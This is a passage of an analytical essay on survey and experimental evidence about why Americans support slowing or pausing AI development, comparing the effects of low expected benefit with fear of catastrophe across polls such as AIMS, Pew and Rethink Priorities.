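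Support for slowing AI in the survey varied with the question. Sentience Institute reports that 71% supported regulation that slows AI, but 37% agreed with a statement opposing it. Since those figures add up to 108%, some people almost certainly agreed with both statements. When asked about the pace of AI development, 49% said it was too fast, 30% said it was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were unsure. The 71% excludes people with no opinion, which explains part of the difference between 71% and 49%. People may also find it easier to agree with a statement about slowing AI than to pick "too fast" from a list of options.

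### Adding trust, then risk

Bullock and colleagues predicted support for slowing AI and for bans in three steps. They started with background characteristics, such as age and politics, and how often people came across AI. They then added trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself, and finally perceived risk. The coefficients below are standardised and come from the last step.

| | Slowing | Bans |
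|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by background and exposure to AI | 8% | 6% |
| Variation explained with trust added | 28% | 20% |
| Variation explained with perceived risk added | 46% | 46% |
| Coefficient for perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Coefficient for trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Coefficient for trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Coefficient for trust in AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |

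Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for both policies. With the other predictors held fixed, someone who scored two points higher on perceived risk would score about 0.9 points higher on support for slowing AI.

Adding perceived risk to a model that already included trust and background raised the explained variation in support for slowing AI by 18 percentage points. Perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing, so it would have explained 36% of the variation (0.60²) on its own. About half of what risk could explain therefore overlaps with trust and background.

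Some of that overlap may come from the questions about companies. In response to one, 27% of people said they trusted the creators of an AI to control all its current and future versions, according to Sentience Institute's *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. Losing control of AI is central to the argument that it could kill everyone. Someone who doubts that companies can keep control may therefore be worried about a catastrophe, but in the regression that doubt counts as low trust.

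The government scale has a similar problem. Two of its three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, not whether people trust them to do it well. But these two questions are the analysis's closest measure of how much a delay would reduce the risk, which is *D* in the rule for when waiting is worthwhile. People who think nobody could enforce a slowdown have little reason to want one. When Bullock and colleagues replaced the scale with the single question about trust, the coefficient for slowing fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Believing that governments can regulate AI may therefore matter at least as much as trusting them.

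In the 2021 survey on regulation, conservatives were less supportive of government rules. In AIMS, political orientation did not predict support for slowing AI, even though two of the three statements mentioned government regulation. Conservatives were slightly more supportive of bans, but not after controlling for perceived risk. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, since ChatGPT came out in between, but support for regulation in general looks like a poor guide to support for slowing AI.

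### Extinction and other harms

Only one of the four risk statements was about extinction, so the coefficient of 0.49 does not show that fear of catastrophe drives support for slowing. That statement averaged 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4, while the one about harm to future generations averaged 5.07. A person worried that AI will take their grandchildren's jobs could score high on the scale without thinking about extinction.

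The difference between those averages probably exaggerates how much more people worry about other harms than about extinction. To agree with the extinction statement, respondents had to think extinction was *likely*, but they could agree with the other three if they thought only that AI *may* be harmful. Someone who gives both extinction and mass unemployment a 10% chance could reasonably reject the extinction statement and accept the others.

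Bullock and colleagues could have dropped the extinction statement from the scale and got nearly the same coefficients. The scale's reliability was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, which implies that answers to the four statements correlated at about 0.65 on average. If every pair correlated equally, a scale made from only the three harm statements would correlate with the full scale at about 0.98.

Sentience Institute found that 48% of respondents agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 71% supported regulation to slow AI. So at least 23% of respondents, about a third of the supporters, supported slowing AI without agreeing that extinction was likely. This figure is approximate because the people without an opinion may differ between the two questions. A belief that extinction is likely doesn't explain their support, but many of them may still have thought it possible, and even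 a small chance can justify a delay if the delay would reduce it.

A better test would enter extinction and the other harms into the regression separately. The survey's own report, Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey Supplement 2023*, already puts them in separate indices. One combines the extinction statement with statements about controlling AI and the importance of AI safety, and another combines the three harm statements. The data are public, as Pauketat, Ladak and colleagues explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, but a search in October 2026 found no published results from such a regression. Because a single extinction question is a noisier measure than an average of three harm questions, the regression would probably attribute to the harm statements some of the association between perceived extinction risk and support for slowing AI.

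The larger coefficient for bans could reflect fear of catastrophe, since two of the three bans concern AI smarter than humans, or it could reflect some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Agreement gave a high score on every risk and ban statement, so this tendency would strengthen the correlation between those two scales. The slowing scale includes a reversed statement, which would reduce the effect on its correlation with perceived risk. The ban on sentient AI is also harder to interpret, because some people may support it to prevent AI from suffering.

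### What a missing benefit question could hide

The supplement had no question about how much good people expected from AI, so some of the coefficient for risk could reflect expected benefit instead. One can estimate roughly how strongly expected benefit would have to predict support for slowing AI before it became a stronger predictor than risk.

The calculation needs the correlation between perceived risk and expected benefit, which AIMS can't supply. The German ratings of AI gave −0.64 across people. To avoid juggling minus signs, suppose benefit is scored in reverse, so that a high score means low expected benefit and the correlation with risk becomes 0.64. Let *b* be the unknown correlation between low expected benefit and support for slowing. The two-predictor formula used for the German data then gives

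risk coefficient = (0.60 − 0.64 × *b*) / 0.59

low-benefit coefficient = (*b* − 0.64 × 0.60) / 0.59.

The table shows the results for several values of *b*:

| Correlation of low expected benefit with slowing (*b*) | Coefficient for risk | Coefficient for low expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.31 |
| 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

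Low expected benefit would be the better predictor only if *b* were above 0.60. This doesn't depend on the German figure, because in a regression with only two predictors, the one that correlates more strongly with the outcome always gets the larger coefficient. If *b* is around 0.40, benefit adds almost nothing to what risk already predicts, even though people who expect less benefit from AI are clearly more likely to want it slowed. In that case, a survey that asked only about benefit would seem to support the low-benefit explanation.

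For benefit to remove risk's coefficient entirely, *b* would have to be about 0.94, which is 0.60 divided by 0.64. This threshold depends on the German figure of 0.64 for the correlation between risk and benefit. If that correlation is weaker than 0.60, *b* would have to be above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. In the survey of nine countries by Jungherr and colleagues, the correlation between risk and benefit was no stronger than about 0.39.

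The calculation also assumes that the survey measures everything without error. The slowing scale had a reliability of 0.77, so no actual measure of benefit could be expected to correlate with it at much more than √0.77, or 0.88, which is below the 0.94 required. Correcting the risk and slowing scales for their unreliability raises the correlation between them from 0.60 to 0.60 / √(0.88 × 0.77), or about 0.73. For risk's coefficient to disappear, low expected benefit, if also measured perfectly, would have to correlate with support for slowing at more than 0.73. Error in the German ratings may also make the relation between risk and benefit look weaker than it is. If the true correlation between them were 0.80, risk's coefficient would disappear when *b* reached about 0.91.

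Several other assumptions are harder to check. Germans judged 15 assorted predictions about AI, while Americans in AIMS answered four general statements, so the correlation may not transfer. The formula assumes every relationship is linear and leaves out trust. It also can't establish causation. If expecting little good from AI made people see it as more dangerous, an effect that the regression attributes to risk could originate in low expected benefit. That seems unlikely to explain much, because in experiments on older technologies, texts that lowered perceived benefit hardly changed perceived risk.

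So expected benefit could well have reduced the coefficient on perceived risk, but it could replace risk as a predictor only if it were exceptionally strongly related to support for slowing AI. This is evidence against the low-benefit explanation of why people differ. It is weaker evidence for the catastrophe explanation, because most of the "risk" in the calculation is unspecified harm.

### Stand-ins for expected benefit

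Some of the AIMS questions measure attitudes similar to expected benefit. Trust in AI, which covered chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI, correlated with support for slowing at −0.46. If expected benefit had the same correlation, *b* would be 0.46, and the formula would give coefficients of about 0.52 for risk and 0.13 for low expected benefit. But a person might expect AI to find new medicines and still not trust a chatbot's advice about the medicines they take, so the true value of *b* could be some way above or below 0.46.

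Frequent contact with AI might also show people what it is good for. In the first step of the analysis, people who encountered AI more often, in use or in the news and fiction, were less supportive of slowing, with a coefficient of −0.16. That relation vanished once trust entered the model. (The full model appears to show it coming back with the opposite sign, at 0.16, but this is probably a misprint. The entry is identical to the one for trust in government, and a second version of the model gives −0.03.)

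Respondents also reported how much admiration, awe, pride, compassion, excitement and respect they felt towards AI. Those who felt more of these emotions tended to see less risk. Bullock and colleagues left the emotions out of their models, but adding them would help test whether the affect heuristic explains the link between perceived risk and support for slowing AI.

The most direct evidence on benefit may come from two questions about a six-month pause. Respondents were told in one that technology leaders wanted a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and in the other that critics of the pause thought AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits". Sentience Institute's policy summary reports that 69% supported a pause, but doesn't specify which wording the figure refers to. Much lower support on the second question would suggest that reminding people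 of the benefits matters. It could also mean that the first question raised support by mentioning the risks or technology leaders' concern about them. Separating these explanations would require a third version with no argument in it.

### Later waves and other studies

Later AIMS data add little on slowing AI, because the statements about slowing were part of a one-off supplement in 2023 and the main survey concentrates on sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes the latest wave found, from November and December 2024. In 2024, 66% of a nationally representative sample supported banning the development of sentient AI. It is unclear whether this is an increase from 2023, because Sentience Institute's publications give both 62% and 69% for that year, perhaps from different questions.

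The 2024 wave is more useful for comparing samples. Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,099 people recruited as before and 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a website many researchers use to find participants. Both samples were meant to represent Americans, but 64% of the Prolific sample had had a conversation with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the other sample. Prolific users also saw less threat from AI (4.47 against 4.72 on the seven-point scale), and only 57% of them supported the ban.

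The evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI learn what it is good for and become less keen to restrict it. Pauketat and colleagues estimate that differences in exposure to AI account for about 22% of the gap in caution about sentient AI, a measure that includes support for the ban. But when they consider demographics and experience together, almost all of the gap remains unexplained, because some of the other differences work in the opposite direction. Researchers who recruit through Prolific may therefore find less support for restrictions than there is among the public, and they can't fix this just by adjusting for age or AI use.

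To settle whether low expected benefit explains public support for slowing AI, a study would need to predict that support from both expected benefit and perceived catastrophe risk. Non-exhaustive searches in October 2026 found no such study from 2025 or 2026. Among the closest studies, Jungherr and colleagues measured risk and benefit separately but asked about military AI, while Palm and colleagues and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* each measured both on a single scale and did not ask about slowing AI.

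Palm and colleagues also asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on jobs, healthcare, public safety, education and quality of life. The answers show where people expect good and where they expect harm, but each question still combines expected benefit and harm into one answer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* includes a separate question about how predictable AI's consequences are. This question could be useful in a study of support for slowing AI, since people may want to wait simply because they don't know what AI will do.

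Some of the questions such a study would need already exist. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), Americans rated the risks and benefits of generative AI separately for society and for themselves. About 40% thought it very or extremely risky for society, but only 23% thought so for themselves. The corresponding figures for benefit were 22% and 21%. High risk ratings were therefore much more common than high benefit ratings for society, but only slightly more common for personal effects. A study of support for slowing AI that measured only expected personal effects could miss much of what worries people.

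## People who expect good from AI and still want it slowed

One can count the people each explanation leaves out instead of comparing coefficients. The low-benefit explanation does not easily account for people who expect a lot of good from AI and still want it slowed. For the catastrophe explanation, the difficult cases are people who want AI slowed even though they think a catastrophe very unlikely. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) gives figures for a rough count of both groups, from a poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities.

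The poll took place on 14 April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause, so it measured early reactions. Elsey and Moss used a statistical model to estimate the views of all US adults from the answers of 2,444 Prolific respondents. In the question about the pause, respondents read that some technology leaders had signed the letter, along with the view of others who disagreed. An estimated 51% of adults supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know.

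Most supporters of slowing AI can't have been predicting disaster. When asked to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, compared with 42% who chose nuclear war. 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected more harm, 19% expected an even balance and 2% had no opinion.

### What the totals prove

The same respondents answered all these questions, so the totals set a minimum on how far the groups overlap. Even if all of the 31% who expected net harm were among the 51% who supported a pause, that leaves at least 20% of adults, or about two in five supporters, who backed a pause without expecting AI to do more harm than good.

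The same subtraction works for other beliefs in the poll:

| Belief | Share of adults who held it | Minimum share who backed a pause without holding it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good | 31% | 20% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% | 42% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% | 29% |
| Worry about AI in daily life, a fair amount or more | 28% | 23% |

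These minimums could be off by a few points, since each total is a rounded estimate with its own margin of error.

More than half of supporters did not think extinction even moderately likely within 50 years. That rules out the simplest form of the catastrophe explanation, in which nearly everyone who wants a pause expects AI to kill us. But some supporters may still think extinction is "slightly likely", and a slight chance can be enough to justify a short delay. The 4% figure is even weaker evidence about probability, because respondents could choose only one cause. In an online discussion of the poll, Rethink Priorities pointed out that AI might be many people's second choice.

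The totals are also weaker evidence against the low-benefit explanation than they seem, because they don't prove that anyone who expected net good supported a pause. The people who expected net harm, expected an even balance or had no opinion add up to 52%, just enough to account for all the supporters. Someone who expects good and harm to balance loses nothing by waiting, so the low-benefit explanation applies to them too.

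It would be very strange, though, if no optimists had supported a pause, because everyone else would then have had to support it. Suppose that 80% of those who expected net harm supported a pause, along with half of those who expected an even balance or had no opinion. Together they would account for about 35 points of the support, and the remaining 16 points would come from optimists, a third of whom would then have supported a pause. The 80% and the half are guesses, but the totals do show that at least 23% of adults expected net good and did not oppose a pause (48% minus the 25% who opposed it).

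The totals also don't prove that anyone supported a pause without either expecting net harm or thinking extinction moderately likely. If the groups holding those two beliefs didn't overlap, they would make up 53% of adults, again enough to include every supporter. But they must overlap a good deal, since people who think AI may well kill everyone rarely expect it to do more good than harm. If all of the 22% who think extinction moderately likely were among the 31% who expect net harm, at least 20% of adults would have backed a pause while holding neither belief.

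### Net good can be a small good

People can answer "more good than harm" even if they expect the good to exceed the harm only slightly. In the earlier arithmetic, the people who expected benefits of 3 and 12 a year would both give this answer, though the second would lose ten times as much by waiting. So someone who gave this answer in the poll may still have expected to lose little from a slowdown.

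The answer also depends on whether people include catastrophe when they weigh good against harm. Someone might think AI will probably be a great help, with a 2% chance that it destroys everything. They will say "more good than harm" if they report the most likely outcome, but may say the opposite if they multiply the loss by its probability. I suspect most people report the most likely outcome, but we can't tell from the poll.

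Elsey and Moss let respondents distinguish "more good" from "much more good". People who gave either answer were especially likely to oppose a pause, as the low-benefit explanation predicts. Their regression also included worry about AI, the expected chance of extinction within 50 years, and background characteristics such as age and party. Expecting extinction and worrying more were each associated with support for a pause.

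That regression comes closer than AIMS to directly comparing the two explanations, because it includes extinction separately from other harms. But it doesn't separate benefit from harm, and Elsey and Moss suggest that the question about good and harm may capture people's overall view of how good or bad AI is. Including worry also complicates the comparison, because if believing in extinction makes people worry, and worry makes them want a pause, some of the belief's effect is counted as an effect of worry.

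One contrast in the results supports the catastrophe explanation. People who thought extinction was likely were more likely to support a pause, but the link between that belief and support for an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration was not robust. People who expected more good than harm were more likely to oppose both. Fear of extinction may therefore matter more for support for slowing AI than for support for regulation in general, which would make sense if people think a drug-style regulator would be of little use against a machine that escapes control.

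Fear of superintelligence is a poor explanation for the age and sex differences in support for a pause, which could have many other causes. The oldest respondents were the most supportive, although older people were less likely to expect extinction and more doubtful that AI would ever surpass human intelligence. Women were more supportive than men, although they too were more doubtful about superhuman AI. They also expected less good from AI than men did.

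### Fewer optimists by 2026

The 48% share who expected net good was high even for 2023. Elsey and Moss compared it with a Monmouth University poll from that January, in which only 9% expected more good than harm and 46% expected equal amounts. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which probably made respondents think of alarming machines, and gave them fewer answers to choose from. In an April 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 38% expected more good and 44% more harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The wording of these polls varies too much to measure a trend.

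A February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026) allows the same subtraction with recent figures. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow. Only 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a negative one (Tech Newsday, *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, 2026).

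At least 23% of adults thought AI was moving too fast without expecting it to be bad for society, close to the 2023 minimum of 20%. But the largest possible share who thought so while expecting a positive effect has fallen. Only 16% of adults expected a positive effect, so even if all of them thought AI was moving too fast, they would make up about a quarter of the 63% who held that view. Roughly three quarters or more of that group did not expect AI to do society good on balance. The figures can't show whether they expected few benefits or large harms.

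Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults to 49% in two years, so at least 12% of adults both used chatbots and thought AI was advancing too quickly. These people presumably benefit from AI, but they may be content with the AI they already have.

### Good reasons to build advanced AI

Most polls ask about "AI" in general, a term that could include spam filters. The Future of Life Institute paid for a survey that described the systems people might want to stop. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results, from 2,000 US adults who answered online between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

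The institute has a position on the issue. It led the 2023 open letter, as *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* notes, and it presents the new results as a mandate for independent oversight. Its position is a reason to examine the survey's wording closely, though the survey gave respondents arguments for both sides.

Respondents read that "expert-level AI" could pursue complex goals on its own and match skilled people at work such as medicine, law and research, while "superhuman AI" would far exceed the best humans at almost every mental task and could improve itself. They also read that supporters of each expected benefits and critics warned of risks. They then judged whether each benefit on a list was a good reason to develop the technology, and whether each risk on another list was a good reason not to.

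| Reason | Good reason | Bad reason |
|---|---|---|
| *To develop expert-level AI* | | |
| Curing diseases | 83% | 8% |
| Education and healthcare for everyone | 75% | 11% |
| Faster economic growth | 70% | 11% |
| *Not to develop expert-level AI* | | |
| Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways | 64% | 20% |
| Mass unemployment | 61% | 25% |
| *To develop superhuman AI* | | |
| Creating abundance and eliminating scarcity | 66% | 13% |
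| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58% | 22% |
| *Not to develop superhuman AI* | | |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66% | 23% |
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 23% |

Yet 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and another 40% wanted to wait for proof that it was safe and controllable. For superhuman AI, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and 64% wanted either that or to wait for proof. Only 5% wanted either kind developed as quickly as possible.

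Since 83% of respondents thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI and 64% supported a pause, at least 47% must have said both. So most supporters of a pause, nearly three quarters at minimum, saw a good reason to develop the technology. The minimum overlap implied by the Rethink Priorities totals is much smaller.

A person who thinks AI will never cure anything can still agree that a cure would be a good reason to build it. The survey question measures how much people would value a benefit if it came, not how likely they think it is. Low expected benefit could therefore still explain why some people want AI slowed, if they would love a cure for cancer but doubt that AI will find one.

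The risk questions have the same gap, so 66% is not the share who think extinction likely. The good-reason figures are also suspiciously even, ranging from 59% to 66% across all 12 risks on the two lists, with extinction only five points above mass unemployment. The Future of Life Institute reports that extinction, human enfeeblement and concentrated power topped the list. That is roughly true, but their lead is too small to show that these risks worry people more than job losses do. It is also hard to believe that 23% of Americans consider extinction a bad reason to hold back. Some of them probably think it far-fetched, and others may have ticked "very bad" to mean that extinction itself would be very bad.

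The benefit ratings loosely test Jones's model, in which longer lives justify much more risk than greater wealth does. For expert-level AI, more people favoured cures (83%) than growth (70%), as the model would predict. But for superhuman AI, more people favoured abundance (66%) than an end to disease, ageing and death (58%). Many people apparently want medicine to cure them but don't want to live indefinitely, so the prospect of extreme longevity might do less to win their support for AI than Jones's or Bostrom's model suggests.

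#### Knowing more and wanting more caution

Bryson Gillette also tested respondents on 16 questions about what AI can already do.

| | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |
| Potential extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 79% | 65% | 48% |
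| Would never develop expert-level AI, or only once proven safe | 71% | 58% | 45% |
| Would never develop superhuman AI, or only once proven safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |

High scorers were the most enthusiastic about cures and the most cautious about development. If cautious people differed from others mainly in seeing little good in AI, the last two rows should run in the opposite direction. Similarly, many of the AI experts Pew surveyed expected to benefit from AI and still worried about too little regulation.

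The test's design may explain some of this result. Two of the abilities it covered were deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly reflects having heard alarming things about AI. Low scorers were less likely to rate almost any reason as good, whether for or against development, and some may not have been reading carefully. People who called themselves experienced with AI leaned the opposite way from high scorers. Among daily users, 39% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. Heavy regulation was the AI workers' most popular option, though, so at least a few of them must have supported both.

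### Reasons in people's own words

In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 adults, Pew let people type their own reasons, which avoided the risk that a ready-made list would prompt them to endorse reasons they had never considered. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report that 57% rated AI's risks for society as high or very high. For its benefits, 25% chose high or very high, 41% medium, and 18% low or very low, while 15% weren't sure.

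The typical answer on benefits was "medium". The minority who saw little benefit was too small to account for most of the public's unease, unless a medium benefit also counts as low. There was also little sign that Americans were dismissing AI as hype. Only 21% said people had made AI out to be a bigger deal than it really is, while 36% said a smaller deal.

In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), about 15% of adults rated both risks and benefits as high. That is 60% of those who rated benefits high, slightly more than the 57% of all adults who rated risks high, so seeing great benefits evidently didn't stop people from seeing great risks. This looks quite different from the strong inverse relation in the German ratings, but the comparison is complicated by unsure people, who count as "not high" on both questions. If the people unsure about risks were mostly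 also unsure about benefits, around 65–70% of those who rated benefits medium or low would have rated risks high, compared with 60% of those who rated benefits high, which is a mild inverse relation.

People with postgraduate degrees were more likely than those with a high school education or less to rate the benefits of AI high (33% versus 20%), and also more likely to rate the risks high (61% versus 51%).

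Pew Research Center (2025) asked half the sample to explain their benefit rating and the other half to explain their risk rating. The table compares the reasons people gave for rating the risks high with the reasons they gave for rating the benefits low. Some answers fell into more than one category.

| Main reason | Rated risks high | Rated benefits low |
|---|---|---|
| AI erodes human abilities and connections | 27% | 32% |
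| It makes information less accurate | 18% | 8% |
| Humans may lose control of it | 17% | 7% |
| People will use it for bad purposes | 11% | 7% |
| Job loss | 9% | 7% |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | 11% |
| General dislike, or AI is unnecessary | 1% | 9% |
| No answer | 16% | 22% |

The right-hand column shows why expected benefit is hard to measure. When asked why AI's benefits were low, most people who answered described a harm, and the most common harm was the same one that led others to rate the risks high. Only 9% said that they disliked AI or that it was unnecessary, the closest answer to the one Europeans gave about GM food. Many respondents seem to have taken "benefits" to mean benefits minus harms, even though Pew asked about risks and benefits separately. Using such a rating in a regression would mix some of the effect of ordinary harms into the estimated effect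 of low expected benefit.

Catastrophe was a minor theme. The 17% who mentioned control included 9% who wrote about AI taking over and 8% who wrote about having no control over it. Even those who wrote about AI taking over might have meant that machines would take over jobs or daily life. If they all meant something like extinction, they would be about 5% of adults, since these percentages cover only the 57% who rated the risks high. That is close to the 4% in the Rethink Priorities poll who named AI as the most likely cause of extinction, though the questions are very different.

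People who rated the benefits high most often wrote about efficiency (41%). Improvements to health, medicine and research came up in 13% of their answers, or about 3% of all adults. In Bryson Gillette's survey, by contrast, 83% endorsed curing diseases when they saw it on a list. People appear to value medical progress highly but rarely think of it when they think of AI. If so, they would expect to lose little from a pause, because existing systems already save time.

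Pew also found that only 21% of respondents were extremely or very concerned that people would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI, while 51% were that concerned about people becoming less able to do things on their own. These answers are consistent with a public that worries more about moving too fast than too slowly, though reluctance to use AI isn't the same as support for slowing its development.

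### A question that supplies the reasons

The polling firm Verasight put a benefit directly into a question about pace. In January 2024, it told respondents that some people wanted to speed AI up because it would bring technology that "makes our lives better and our economies richer". Others wanted to slow it down because it "poses safety risks and could disrupt workers' livelihoods". Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 (speed up) to 7 (slow down). Verasight's *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% chose the slower side, 24% the faster side and 29% the midpoint, from 1,000 answers. (The page also mentions 3,000 respondents, presumably the whole survey.)

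Support for slowing AI thus persists when people are reminded of its possible benefits. But the question can't show whether catastrophe matters more to them than jobs, because it mentions both in the same sentence. People who fear losing their jobs to robots and people who fear extinction would both choose 7, and so might people who ignored both arguments and just dislike AI.

In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause, until stronger regulations were in place, on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks. This question mentioned no benefits. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour and 16% against. Among people who took a side, support was about 80%, compared with 66% for slowing in 2024.

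Support for slowing AI was 14 points lower when the question mentioned the benefits, but that question also came 18 months later, concerned more powerful systems and offered a pause with a condition for ending it. Any of these differences could explain the gap. YouGov's 2023 polls allow a closer comparison because they used three versions of one question about the open letter. Elsey and Moss report that support was 60% in the version that included a statement from opponents and 58–61% across all three. The one short counterargument seems to have made little difference.

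Verasight's 67% is close to the 64% support that the Future of Life Institute found for a pause on similar systems. Verasight paid for its own survey, so the high support in the institute's survey probably isn't due only to the sponsor's views.

### What reasons can show about causes

When people explain an opinion, they report what comes to mind and seems sensible to say, which may not be what produced the opinion. A man who distrusts AI because a chatbot unsettled him might write about misinformation, which he had read about that morning. Convincing him that AI would never spread a false story might not change how much he wants it slowed.

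When Pew asked Americans in 2025 to explain in their own words why they rated AI's risks high, few gave AI takeover as their main reason, so it was probably not at the front of most people's minds. Ordinary harms came up much more often. But people were explaining a rating of risk or benefit, and someone who worries about AI may not want to slow it. A person concerned mainly about lazy schoolchildren, for example, may just want different homework rules. The most common reason also isn't necessarily the most important one. A person can mention job losses first because they seem likely, and still care more about a small chance of extinction.

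People's stated reasons are especially likely to understate the role of low expected benefit, because it removes an objection to waiting, and people rarely cite the absence of an objection as a reason. A driver who supports a lower speed limit on their street will talk about children and accidents. They probably won't add that they are never in a hurry there, even if they would oppose the same limit on the road they take to work. Similarly, someone who expects to lose little from a pause will explain their support by naming a risk, because the pause is meant to address that risk. To find out whether their low expectations mattered, a researcher would have to raise those expectations and see whether they still supported the pause.

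## Experiments that change what people read about AI's benefits and harms

An experiment can test whether low expectations of AI make people more willing to slow it. Researchers randomly assign half the participants to read about AI's benefits and the other half to read an unrelated text. The two groups should be about equal in age, conservatism and fondness for technology, so if the group that read about benefits then supports slowing AI less, a general liking for AI can't explain the difference.

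Random assignment shows only that the text made a difference, though, so researchers also have to measure which beliefs it changed.

Non-exhaustive searches in October 2026 found no published experiment that varied both expected benefit and catastrophe risk and then measured support for slowing AI. In some unpublished studies, people read warnings of extinction and then answered questions about a pause, but a warning alone tests only the catastrophe-risk explanation. The closest published experiments measured other outcomes, mostly beliefs about AI or support for regulating it.

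### Headlines about extinction, everyday harms and benefits

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

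One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point version of the question, the increase was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if all were false.

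The experiments did not consistently support the complaint about distraction. In the first, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. In the third, the increase was 0.12 points and was not statistically significant after the correction. If warnings about extinction make people think worse of AI in general, they could increase support for slowing it partly by raising concern about ordinary harms, and a researcher who measured only fear of catastrophe would miss that.

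The capability question was ambiguous because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Someone can believe AI is capable of killing everyone and still think it very unlikely to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. In the third experiment, people rated existential risks as less likely than immediate risks or benefits, but rated the impact of all three about the same. Those impact ratings are hard to take literally, since they imply that extinction would matter no more than biased software.

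Hoes and Gilardi measured some policy preferences, asking about a petition for responsible AI development and, in the second experiment, about support for AI governance. The 19 outcomes they list do not include support for slowing AI, and the article reports results only for beliefs. Since the data are public, someone could check whether the headlines about benefits lowered support for governance, which is the comparison most relevant to the low-benefit explanation.

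A longer warning seems to change people's overall view of AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. (The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little sign that it does.) After the warning, readers thought AI's effect on society was less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on the first change were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they hadn't.

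The evidence was inconclusive on whether the same readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, possibly because Hou and colleagues used different statements about control before and after the reading, although they repeated the question about society. They also compared readers' answers with their earlier ones rather than with a control group's, so answering the question about society twice could have caused some of the shift. That question combined benefit and harm, so the readers may have come to expect less good, more harm or both.

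### Jobs, costs and first-hand use

In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) tested the effect of reading about an ordinary harm, technology's impact on jobs. Participants read about its effect on routine, repetitive work, its effect on white-collar work, or a placebo text. Heinrich and Witko expected news about jobs to raise support for regulation, especially among people who did the type of work described. The average response was modest, but people who knew more about technology responded strongly in the expected direction.

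So expecting harm well short of catastrophe can make at least some people want more regulation. The role of knowledge is less certain, because Heinrich and Witko assigned the texts at random but couldn't do the same with people's knowledge of technology. People who know about technology may also be better educated or read more carefully, and either could make a text affect them more.

*Artificial Intelligence May Let Firms Struggle or Thrive*, a follow-up by Heinrich, Archer and Witko, reports two linked experiments about AI's effects on companies and their workers. According to its full title, "it's Workers' Fate" that shapes policy views. If so, telling people that AI will make companies richer may do little to reduce support for slowing it, even if they believe it. A test of the low-benefit explanation needs a benefit that readers expect to reach people like them.

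The result most favourable to the low-benefit explanation comes from *Preferences over AI Regulation*, which tested three types of argument on large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States between April and August 2024. Each type could affect support for regulation in most of the countries. Arguments about the downsides of regulation lowered support the most across most policy areas. Many people may not have thought about what they would lose from regulation or from a pause.

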